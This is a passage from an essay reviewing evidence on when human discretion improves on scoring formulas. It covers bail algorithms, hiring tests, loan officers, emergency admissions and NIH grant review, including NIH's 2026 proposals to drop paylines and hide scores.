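|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 18 | −2 | −394 |
| 80% | 5% | 58 | +22 | −370 |
| 80% | 20% | 206 | +111 | −281 |
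| 10% | 5% | 51 | +29 | −20 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 | +118 | +69 |

A reviewer whose overrides are mostly wrong can therefore still be worth having if exceptions are very valuable and the reviewer recognises most of them. The benefit nearly disappears when the reviewer recognises only 10% of exceptions, which may be a realistic rate for a scientist like Sanger during one of his long gaps.

### What happens when people overrule a score

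*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. Workers hired after a site introduced the test stayed in the job about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because the typical worker left after 99 days, and several weeks of that could be paid training.

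Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Some of the applicants they passed over got a job at the same site later, which allows a more direct comparison. Those rated green, the top rating, stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% estimate is imprecise.

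The firms' records did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because a green applicant had already turned the job down. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. Applying the result to exceptional people is a harder problem, because an extraordinary data-entry clerk is worth little more to a firm than a good one. Hoffman and colleagues accept that managers' private impressions may be more useful in skilled and complex jobs.

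Mistakes do more harm in bail hearings, where judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city whose judges see a risk score and a recommendation but may depart from both. A strict judge releases fewer defendants, so fewer go on to miss court or commit new crimes. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved, so they estimated this from defendants with similar scores whom other judges had released. The comparison is reasonable because cases were assigned to judges almost at random.

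Among people released, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. But the better judges were only 10% of the sample, or about six people. *Man and machine* (2026), a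 review of research on AI and judges, puts the full sample at 62.

An institution that can't identify its best judges in advance could limit how often anyone overrides the formula. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine company, where an algorithm decides how much of each product to restock. Workers who could reduce any order cut inventory by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. Workers who could reduce only two orders per machine cut inventory by 1.28% without losing sales, because they chose better products to override. The limit made them save their overrides for the clearest broken-leg cases. A limit would work less well for reviewers who are most confident when they are wrong.

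Other recent experiments are more favourable to people. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly varied whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (Arizona State University, 2026) describes another field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to question an AI system's recommendations instead of accepting them. Neither experiment focused on exceptional cases, but both show that human judgment can improve on a formula in real work.

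### Whether experts know something the formula does not

An expert can be less accurate than a formula overall and still know something useful that the formula leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge and applies it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse.

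| Rule | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who were sent home | Patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 55% | 1% | 86% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 60% | 2% | 80% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 79% | 27% | 40% |

The doctors made the most mistakes, mainly by admitting many patients who turned out not to need admission. But the cut-off that produced the most correct decisions would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed to stay.

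To find out whether the doctors knew anything beyond the nine facts, Alur and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of patients for whom all nine were the same. The test depended on the 44 pairs in which doctors admitted only one patient and only one turned out to need admission. If the doctors had relied on the nine facts alone, they would have picked the right patient in about half of these pairs. They picked the right patient in 42. No formula based on the nine facts could have done this, because it would have to treat the two patients in each pair alike.

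This is good evidence that the doctors could see real broken legs. But the method needs pairs of similar patients, and a highly unusual patient may have no match. In a follow-up study, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into groups with identical inputs. This produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of members, so they used broader groups of patients whom no simple formula of a chosen type could usefully tell apart. This reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, and a hospital could ask for a doctor's opinion only in the groups where doctors' opinions had helped before. The drawback is that a rare patient ends up in a group with many ordinary ones.

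*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to chest X-rays. Radiologists were no better overall than eight leading algorithms at detecting a partly collapsed lung, but they could improve on the algorithms for a group of nearly 30% of patients. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from reading the same image differently. But a group that large doesn't consist of outliers. These studies support asking experts about particular kinds of cases, but they can't show whether an expert is right about a case unlike any other.

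### Outliers that people missed

Metrics sometimes help identify exceptional people whom experts have overlooked. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programme's IQ test. In 2005, the district began giving every second grader, aged about seven or eight, a short screening test and sent the high scorers on to the IQ test. The IQ score needed for admission stayed the same. The share of disadvantaged children in the programme rose by 180%, and the shares of Hispanic and Black children rose by 130% and 80%.

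These children could already meet the standard, but the adults around them had not put them forward. Because the district defined giftedness largely by an IQ score, the study shows that people overlooked high scorers, but it doesn't show that the test found every kind of gifted child.

University admissions provide a similar example. Many American universities made the SAT and similar tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to help disadvantaged applicants. Dartmouth College brought back its requirement in 2024 after its researchers found that some of these applicants were withholding scores that would have helped them. Three of those researchers, Bruce Sacerdote, Douglas Staiger and Michele Tine, later reported that high-achieving disadvantaged applicants to one elite college had a 10.2% chance of admission if they submitted their scores and a 2.9% chance if they did not. Those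 who submitted scores may also have been stronger in other ways, so submitting them may not explain the whole gap.

The applicants who withheld their scores seem to have compared them with the scores of students already at the college. Admissions officers also considered each applicant's background, so a score that was ordinary for the college could be exceptional for the applicant's school. Applicants from any school could earn a score on the test, but a person had to interpret it. A single national cut-off would have rejected some of the applicants who withheld their scores.

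John Ioannidis and Zacharias Maniadis defend research metrics in *Quantitative research assessment* (2023). They accept that scientists game citation counts but argue that other metrics can expose this, such as the number of a scientist's citations that come from their own papers or from a small group who cite each other. A count of citing papers would have exposed Larry the cat, whose citations came from only a dozen papers. They also want metrics to reward good practice, such as sharing data. Both ideas would help honest scientists whose work competes with inflated records. A check for unusual citation patterns could also flag an honest pioneer whose field has only a few other members, so a person would still have to review the flagged cases.

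### When discretion helps outliers, and when it helps the well connected

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses provides unusually detailed evidence on how people use discretion. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made all its lending decisions. The company then brought loan officers back, partly to reach a wider range of businesses. The system now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. A randomly assigned officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

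Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the system's own terms would have earned. The officers added to profit on average, and added more when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as the reason for a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help with repayments. Each sign of such information in the notes was associated with extra profit of roughly 0.2 to 0.45% of the amount lent.

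The officers added less when they shared a home town with the borrower, when they had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, or when the staff who prepared the application were in remote areas and hard to supervise. These effects were larger, at roughly 0.6 to 1% of the amount lent. The company assigned officers at random, so the home-town result probably doesn't mean that those officers received worse applications. But the study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good but unusual borrowers the officers turned away.

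Chen and colleagues counted a recommendation from an existing client or an acquaintance as useful information, along with the lawsuits and family support. A person who knows the applicant may have seen something that no form would record, but may also want to do a favour. An equally good applicant without such connections cannot supply this evidence.

Decisions to override a formula can also follow group membership rather than the facts of the case. *Man and machine* describes a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. Defendants with an unusual but relevant circumstance gain little from discretion if the judge is responding to something else.

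Discretion is most likely to help an outlier when the formula omits the decisive fact, someone else can check that fact, and the decision-maker later learns how such cases turned out. A patient's use of blood thinners meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet in research or hiring because institutions rarely learn what happened to the people they rejected, although some hiring algorithms are designed to try unfamiliar kinds of applicants to find out.

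Discretion is most likely to favour well-connected people when decisions rest on personal impressions and nobody compares the results with what the formula would have done. Incentives also matter. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly judging its officers on how many of their loans went bad, as well as how many they approved. After that, home-town ties and similar pressures did less damage and the officers' extra information became more valuable, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more damage.

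Applicants' access to the people deciding may matter most. The lender's officers interviewed every applicant whose case they decided, so an unknown borrower had the same half hour as a well-connected one to explain an odd record. Staff at a research funder that drops fixed score cut-offs, as the US National Institutes of Health has done, may know some applicants well and others only from their scores. An exceptional scientist in the second group could have no way to tell staff a decisive fact.

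## What grant review does with unusual research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of outside scientists, called study sections, score applications before NIH staff choose which to fund. An unusual proposal can therefore fail long before the staff consider making an exception for it.

### From a proposal to a percentile

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how its review panels score grant applications. At least three panel members read each application, write critiques and give it a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel generally discusses only the half of the applications with the best average preliminary scores. After the discussion, every member gives a final score, even those not assigned the application, and NIH averages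 these scores.

NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, explains that NIH rounds the average vote to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so an average of 2.43 becomes a score of 24. Many applications also get a percentile, including those for the R01, NIH's main grant for a single research project. NINDS's *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide for applicants to the neurology institute, explains that the percentile ranks an application against the others that the same study section considered at its last three meetings, and a low percentile is good.

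Reviewers don't calculate the overall score from their marks for separate criteria. NIAID tells applicants that a project of very high significance can get an outstanding score even if reviewers are less enthusiastic about the rest. A single reviewer can therefore reward one extreme strength, but averaging across reviewers may cancel the reward. Lower scores are better, so a proposal with preliminary scores of 1, 6 and 6, which average 4.3, ranks below one with three 4s. If the cutoff for discussion falls between the two averages, the reviewer who gave the first proposal a 1 never gets to argue for it.

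To clear a backlog from the government shutdown of late 2025, NIH cut the share of applications that most panels discuss to 30–35%. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends the lower limit to a round with more than 35,000 applications. NIH can still fund applications in the middle third, but panels don't discuss them.

### Whether scores predict results

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants from the same study section and year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A percentile score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations.

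The gap was wider for the most cited research. The same difference in score went with 16% fewer papers among the 5% most cited of their year, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. Scores were also most informative at the top of the ranking. Grants with a percentile near 0 each produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than grants near the 10th percentile, which is as many such papers as the average grant produced. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. These results count against the claim that panels are worst at recognising exceptional work.

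Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair of grants, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, 17% led to no citations.

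The two findings are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, but the standard deviation was 574 and half the grants had 116 or fewer. A 15% difference is about 43 citations, which is small next to the variation among grants with the same score. It would explain only about 0.6% of the variation. Choosing by score can therefore improve the average result of thousands of grants, although the score is nearly useless for predicting how a particular grant will turn out.

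Both studies cover only funded grants, which makes the scores look less informative than they are. The same thing happens when a venture capital firm examines only the deals it made. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If scores and citations followed bell curves, that correlation within the top 20% would imply one of about 0.19 among all applications. This is only a rough correction, since citations are far from a bell curve, but even the corrected figure is low.

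Second, data on funded grants leave out good proposals that were rejected. Li and Agha acknowledge that they could not directly test whether NIH rejects high-potential applications. They think it unlikely because, among funded grants, those with better scores tended to produce more influential research. That inference is weakest for unusual proposals, because if a panel misunderstands one and scores it badly, it usually isn't funded and so doesn't appear in the data.

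About 1% of the grants had scored worse than the 50th percentile, and NIH staff had funded them as exceptions. Among these grants, those with worse scores tended to be cited more. Because staff selected them, they are not typical of rejected proposals, but they suggest that panels had underrated some good projects and that staff could find a few of them.

### How much reviewers agree

A proposal's score also depends on who reads it. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement about the applications' quality. Reviewers even differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a university account by Hamilton (2018), each reviewer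 was consistent, but they did not share a standard.

Discussion increased agreement within panels, but different panels still did not agree with each other. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

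Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that NIH had funded all 25 applications that Pier and colleagues studied, so reviewers had little difference in quality to agree about. They examined 2,076 NIH applications from the full range of quality and calculated the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that isn't noise. It was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, a level that psychologists often call good. When they dropped more than about 30% of the applications, starting with the worst-scoring, the estimate fell to zero.

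Part of that drop comes from the method. Erosheva and colleagues chose the better applications using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring, so the remaining averages were bound to be close together. Low agreement can also have causes other than a narrow range of quality. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had not been funded, and the reliability of three reviewers was still only about 0.2.

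Suppose a funder accepts the top 10% of applications by the average score of three reviewers, and that scores follow a bell curve. A proposal that would score two standard deviations above average with an unlimited number of reviewers would be in the top 2–3%. Its chance of a grant is 67% if the three-reviewer average has a reliability of 0.61, and 33% if the reliability is 0.2. Reviewers generally admire this proposal, but an original project that nearly all of them undervalue would do badly however reliable the scores were.

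Choosing different reviewers might not help much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) used data on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard of 0.75. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so removing erratic reviewers would change little. Reviewers selected for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did.

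The Norwegian data also show why close scores can be misleading. The Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores but the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores. This matters when interpreting *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement among experts on Marie Curie fellowships and related EU grants. The high quality of the proposals may partly explain that agreement.

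Reviewers seem to agree more readily about bad proposals than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications but only 33–35% for the best ones. Expertise made almost no difference. Part of the gap arose because the range of fundable scores was narrow, so a small difference of opinion could push a score outside it.

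Disagreement among reviewers might help funders find exceptional projects, as Gius found for start-ups with unusual ideas. The evidence from grants is discouraging so far. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 227 applications that won funding after review by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Better average scores were associated with more citations, but greater disagreement was not. Because all of these applications had average scores good enough to win, the study has no data on divisive proposals that lost.

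### Whether reviewers mark down novelty

Random disagreement among reviewers lowers an unusual proposal's score as often as it raises it. A penalty for novelty would be worse, because adding reviewers would not remove it.

In a 2016 study, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues used a real competition for medical research grants to test whether reviewers penalize novel proposals. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, who did not know the applicants' names. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in earlier research. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to the reviewer's own specialty, perhaps because experts notice more problems in work they know well.

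These two effects could pull in opposite directions for a proposal from outside the field, since its reviewers are likely to be less familiar with the subject. The experiment also did not track how the projects turned out. Combinations of ideas can be new because they are bad, so scoring novel proposals lower is not necessarily a mistake.

Jacqueline Lane and colleagues found one way that discussion could make panels more cautious. In two grant competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 projects and then saw scores, supposedly from other reviewers, that the experimenters had varied at random. Reviewers lowered their own scores more after seeing worse ones than they raised them after seeing better ones. Those who saw worse scores also focused more on finding weaknesses.

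NIH reviewers are in a similar position, because the assigned reviewers reveal their scores before the whole panel votes. Suppose an enthusiast gives 2 and a sceptic gives 6, on a scale where lower is better. If the enthusiast moves to 4 but the sceptic only to 5, the average worsens from 4.0 to 4.5 even though neither has learned anything new about the project. Earlier research that Erosheva and colleagues cite found that scores after discussion did tend to end up closer to the worse of the preliminary scores.

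Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan tested whether the European Research Council, which says it wants risky research with high potential, penalizes applicants with a history of novel work. Applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants than other applicants, especially early in their careers. The study was observational, so these applicants may have differed in other ways. But young scientists with unusual records have less other evidence of their competence, so reviewers' caution could plausibly hurt them most.

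Evidence from journals, however, suggests that reviewing can favour novel work. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, and measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals each manuscript cited were. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Manuscripts also did better if most of their references were conventional, so editors seem to have favoured new ideas that drew mostly on familiar work.

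A journal's reviewers can see whether a new idea worked, but a funder's reviewers have to predict whether it will. The two sets of findings would be consistent if reviewers dislike uncertainty more than novelty. Preliminary results should then help a novel proposal considerably, but a scientist usually needs money to get them.

Citations may also be a poor test of whether panels treat novel work fairly. In a study of papers published in 2001, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely pairs. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited in the long run, but less likely in the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors.

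Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013, which gave their oldest grants decades to accumulate citations but the newest only about five years. A panel that preferred safe projects could appear to have chosen better than it really had, especially among recent grants.

### Judging a grant without the proposal

Reviewers of unusual research need to consider the idea as well as the applicant's record. The Dutch Research Council tested how much the full proposal matters in its 2018 Vidi competition, which awards 800,000 euros to researchers in the earlier part of their careers. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024) analysed the results for 182 applications in the social sciences and humanities in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*

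The council's 58 regular panellists read the full applications and made the funding decisions. The council also recruited 41 "shadow" panellists, whose scores had no effect on funding. It randomly assigned 20 of them to read the full applications and the other 21 to read only the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research. If reviewers could recognise something good or bad in the full text, the shadow panellists who read it should have agreed with the regular panellists more than the other shadow panellists did.

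The table shows how often a shadow panellist and a regular panellist ranked two applications in the same order. If they were guessing, they would agree 50% of the time.

| Score | Shadow panellist read the proposal | Shadow panellist saw only the CV and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| Quality of the researcher | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Quality of the proposal | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Usefulness to society | 52.6% | 53.0% |

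None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant. Two panellists who had both read a pair of proposals agreed on which was better only 53.4% of the time, barely more often than chance. Under the bell-curve assumptions that Simsek and colleagues use, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between two readers' scores, compared with 0.30 for the quality of the researcher. Someone with a brilliant idea and an ordinary CV would then have trouble winning on the idea, because readers wouldn't reliably recognise it.

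The experiment does not show whether reviewers ignored the proposals or read them carefully and reached different conclusions. It was also too small to rule out an important effect of reading the proposal on agreement. Reading it raised overall agreement by 3.7 percentage points, but a rough calculation from the published test gives a plausible range from 6 points lower to 13 points higher. The experiment covered only the first round, before outside experts had read anything, although most applicants go no further.

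The NIH evidence suggests that panels can learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's CV. Li and Agha found that scores still predicted citations after controlling for the applicant's record. But NIH scores come from a whole panel after a discussion, while the Dutch figures compare individuals who had not talked to each other.

The Dutch council later shortened the first round. *‘CV-blind’ grant review divides Dutch scientists*, in Times Higher Education, reports that applicants now submit a CV and an outline of at most 150 words. Those who pass write a full proposal, which expert reviewers judge without seeing the CV. An applicant with a strong idea but a thin record benefits from this second stage only if they pass the first.

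### Katalin Karikó and other famous rejections

Critics of grant review often cite Katalin Karikó, who shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Drew Weissman for discoveries that made mRNA vaccines possible. In 1990, at the University of Pennsylvania, she began applying for grants to develop mRNA treatments, and funders repeatedly turned her down. The university expected researchers in her position to bring in grants, and in 1995 it demoted her.

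Karikó did find support for her work, including from NIH. The cardiologist Elliot Barnathan employed her at first, and later the neurosurgeon David Langer persuaded his department to take her on. In the late 1990s she started working with Weissman, whose record reviewers found easier to support. NIH's funding came mostly through his grants, which supported the research behind their key 2005 paper showing that chemically modified mRNA avoids the inflammation that ordinary mRNA causes. Karikó later held an NIH grant of her own through a small company the two had founded.

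The later success doesn't prove that the first rejections were unreasonable. In 1990 mRNA was unstable and hard to deliver into cells, and the problem of inflammation was unsolved. A reviewer could have correctly judged that the project had a small chance of success. A small chance may be worth funding for a funder of strong-link research, but one success can't show how small the chance was.

Famous rejections cannot give an error rate either, because they leave out the rejected projects that would have failed. The table compares two imaginary funders, each of which turned down ten projects that later led to breakthroughs.

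| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual proposals rejected | 100 | 5,000 |
| Rejected proposals that later led to breakthroughs | 10 | 10 |
| Funded proposals that led to breakthroughs | 2 | 90 |
| Share of rejections that were mistakes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Share of all breakthroughs that the funder rejected | 83% | 10% |

A critic could tell the same ten stories about either funder. Funder A is failing at its job, while Funder B would probably do more harm than good by relaxing its standards to save the ten.

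Such stories can also make the problem look smaller than it is. People know about Karikó because she found other ways to continue, and they would not have heard of an equally able scientist who left research after a third rejection.

Success stories cited in NIH's favour have the same weakness. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* notes that the agency supported most of the landmark studies that led to Nobel prizes, but a funder this large would have supported many future laureates even if its panels had chosen badly.

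Tracking everyone near the funding cut-off gives better evidence than collecting stories. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared junior scientists who narrowly missed an R01 grant with those who narrowly won one. Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH system permanently, but the ones who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers, on average, than the narrow winners. Weaker scientists giving up could explain some of this advantage, but the researchers estimate that it doesn't explain all of it.

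The result suggests that NIH was losing some able people over score differences that meant very little. It doesn't show how many exceptional projects panels reject, because scientists who narrowly miss a grant have already impressed most of their reviewers. The comparison would exclude a proposal that reviewers found too strange to discuss.

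## What funders do instead of ranking by score

Some funders have responded to the weaknesses of grant review by relying less on scores to decide what to fund. NIH has given its staff more freedom to depart from the ranking. Other funders draw lots, let one reviewer decide, or fund people instead of projects.

### Discretion at NIH

Until 2025, about half of NIH's institutes decided most applications by a payline, a published cut-off in review scores. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards* lists the 2024 payline for R01 grants as the 10th percentile, or the 17th for scientists early in their careers. Institutes occasionally skipped an application inside the payline or funded one outside it.

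NIH told its institutes to stop relying on paylines, starting with the January 2026 round of advisory council meetings. Under its Unified Funding Strategy, institute directors consider the reviewers' scores and comments together with their own priorities, the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread of grants and the money available.

Dropping paylines, or score cut-offs, addresses two problems. Cut-offs treat nearly equal proposals differently, and they ignore whatever reviewers did not score. *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives*, by Adams, Aklin and colleagues, presents 13 institute directors' case for the change. Nora Volkow, who runs the drug abuse institute, says that scores alone may not capture early-stage and cross-disciplinary projects. Several other directors expect little to change because their institutes already worked without paylines.

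In August 2026 NIH proposed going further by hiding the scores. Panels would still vote and NIH would average the votes, but it would report only a category. The top quarter of applications would be "most competitive", the next quarter "competitive", and the rest "not discussed". The staff who recommend grants and the councils that advise on them would not see the scores either. NIH argues that scores are imprecise, that emphasizing one number distracts from the reviewers' comments, and that other federal funders already report categories.

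Scores carry some information, even though they are poor at predicting how a single grant will turn out. NIH funded only about 13% of project applications in fiscal year 2025, and at that rate the top category would hold nearly twice as many applications as NIH could fund. If scores and true value follow bell curves and staff choose at random within the category, they would lose about 22% of the advantage that choosing strictly by score has over a lottery among all applicants. To make up that loss, their judgement would have to be about as informative within the category as the score they can't see.

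Staff who saw the score and also used their own knowledge should do even better, unless the score leads them to neglect everything else. NIH's proposal depends on the score having that effect, but NIH gives no evidence that it does.

### What scientists object to

The American Institute of Biological Sciences, or AIBS (2026), notes that only the final score records every panel member's vote after the discussion. The written critiques come from just three reviewers. If one of them persuades a sceptical panel that an odd proposal is excellent, the change of mind shows most clearly in the score. NIH has also shortened the written record while it works through its backlog. It says summaries of panel discussions now consist of bullet points and a sentence on how far the members agreed. Staff could at least use that sentence to spot a divisive proposal.

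Applicants would lose feedback too. Marcum (2026) notes in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review* that "competitive" would cover both a near miss and a project that needs a fundamental redesign. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) expects the loss to be worst for early-career scientists and people in emerging fields, who rely on detailed results to learn what reviewers expect.

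Marcum also warns that program officers, the NIH staff who recommend applications for funding, may build "undocumented, ad hoc shadow rankings" from the critiques. They could do this easily because they would still receive the three reviewers' marks on separate criteria. An unofficial ranking would be noisier than the hidden one because it would leave out the rest of the panel, and nobody outside could check it.

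The directors say their institutes document each decision to fund an application. They don't mention documenting decisions to pass over strong applications, though an institute would need those records to find its false negatives. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, suggests reporting categories alongside the scores and keeping a record that auditors can inspect. AIBS wants a pilot first if NIH goes ahead. Either step would make staff mistakes easier to find while preserving staff discretion.

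NIH took comments until 13 October. The plan was still a proposal in early November, when the Open Research Funders Group (ORFG) published its objections.

### Political influence

Officials who can overrule the staff also have discretion over which applications are funded. *NIH Directors Decide, Except When HHS Says No*, by formernih, the pen name of a program officer who spent 22 years at NIH, relays an investigation that *Nature* published in June 2026. According to *Nature*, senior NIH officials and political appointees at the health department now examine applications that an institute director has already approved, and can send them back. Software also searches each application for 235 disfavoured terms, including "racism" and "fossil fuel". NIH told *Nature* that it has no lists of banned words. The essay is openly hostile to NIH's leaders, but *Nature*'s reporting draws on internal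 documents as well as anonymous officials.

A word list is also a crude metric, because it flags any application that contains a listed term, whatever the project is about. So a funder that drops its numerical cut-off may still not look more closely at unusual cases.

The White House also planned a committee that could veto NIH grants. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called adding an ideological board to the process a "very, very dangerous and bad idea" (Mogensen, *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge*). The administration backed off in September 2026, but the plan could return in a new form, according to Lim, Everett and Talcott (2026) in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback*.

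Governments have a legitimate say in what public research is for, and a good proposal may duplicate work that NIH already supports. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, compared this to a baseball team that needs a centre fielder and so leaves a better shortstop in the minor leagues. Published scores help outsiders distinguish such choices from favouritism by showing how far a decision departed from the reviewers' view.

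### Which scores won grants

The first signs of how the new system works come from a pseudonymous scientist's blog post, *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026). It reports that in fiscal year 2025, before the ban on paylines, NIH funded nearly all applications only down to the 4th percentile, compared with about the 9th in earlier years. NIH (2026) attributes the tighter funding to a rise in applications and a fall in new awards, which happened partly because it paid for more projects in full at the start.

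The blogger DrugMonkey looked up which applications from a panel they had served on won funding for 2026. Few did, and some of those had unremarkable scores, while many proposals that the blogger remembered as being in the best 10% seemed to have missed out. We would expect this if staff were using their new freedom. But the evidence is one reviewer's memory of one panel, without the final scores, and it can't show whether the surprising winners were better projects.

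*Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (Association of American Medical Colleges, 2026) counts 15,680 new and competing grants in fiscal year 2026. That is only 2% below 2024, after a 19% fall in 2025, but the report doesn't break the count down by score.

Staff can now also select applications for funding from the middle third, which panels no longer discuss. According to NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026), these applications get three written critiques but no final score.

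Even without a panel discussion, a divisive proposal could benefit, since a program officer can read the enthusiastic reviewer's critique and act on it. Proposals in the bottom third can't benefit this way. NIH suggests that applicants discuss their chances with program staff, which is easier for applicants who already know the staff.

Reviewers may adapt too. DrugMonkey asks, half in jest, whether they should now call a 50-year-old applicant "young" or praise a university's location, since staff have been told to consider such things. If they did, removing the cut-off would have led reviewers to game their written comments instead of their scores.

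### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund and the funder draws lots among them, so neither reviewers nor staff make the final choice. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two of the scientists who found that NIH percentiles were only weakly related to citations, proposed this for NIH in 2016. They argued that panels can recognise poor proposals but cannot reliably rank the good ones.

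The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. A panel checks whether each anonymous proposal is viable and could transform a field, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation chose some projects by jury and others by lottery in a scheme for daring research, and the British Academy has used a lottery for small grants since 2022. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals too close to the cut-off to separate.

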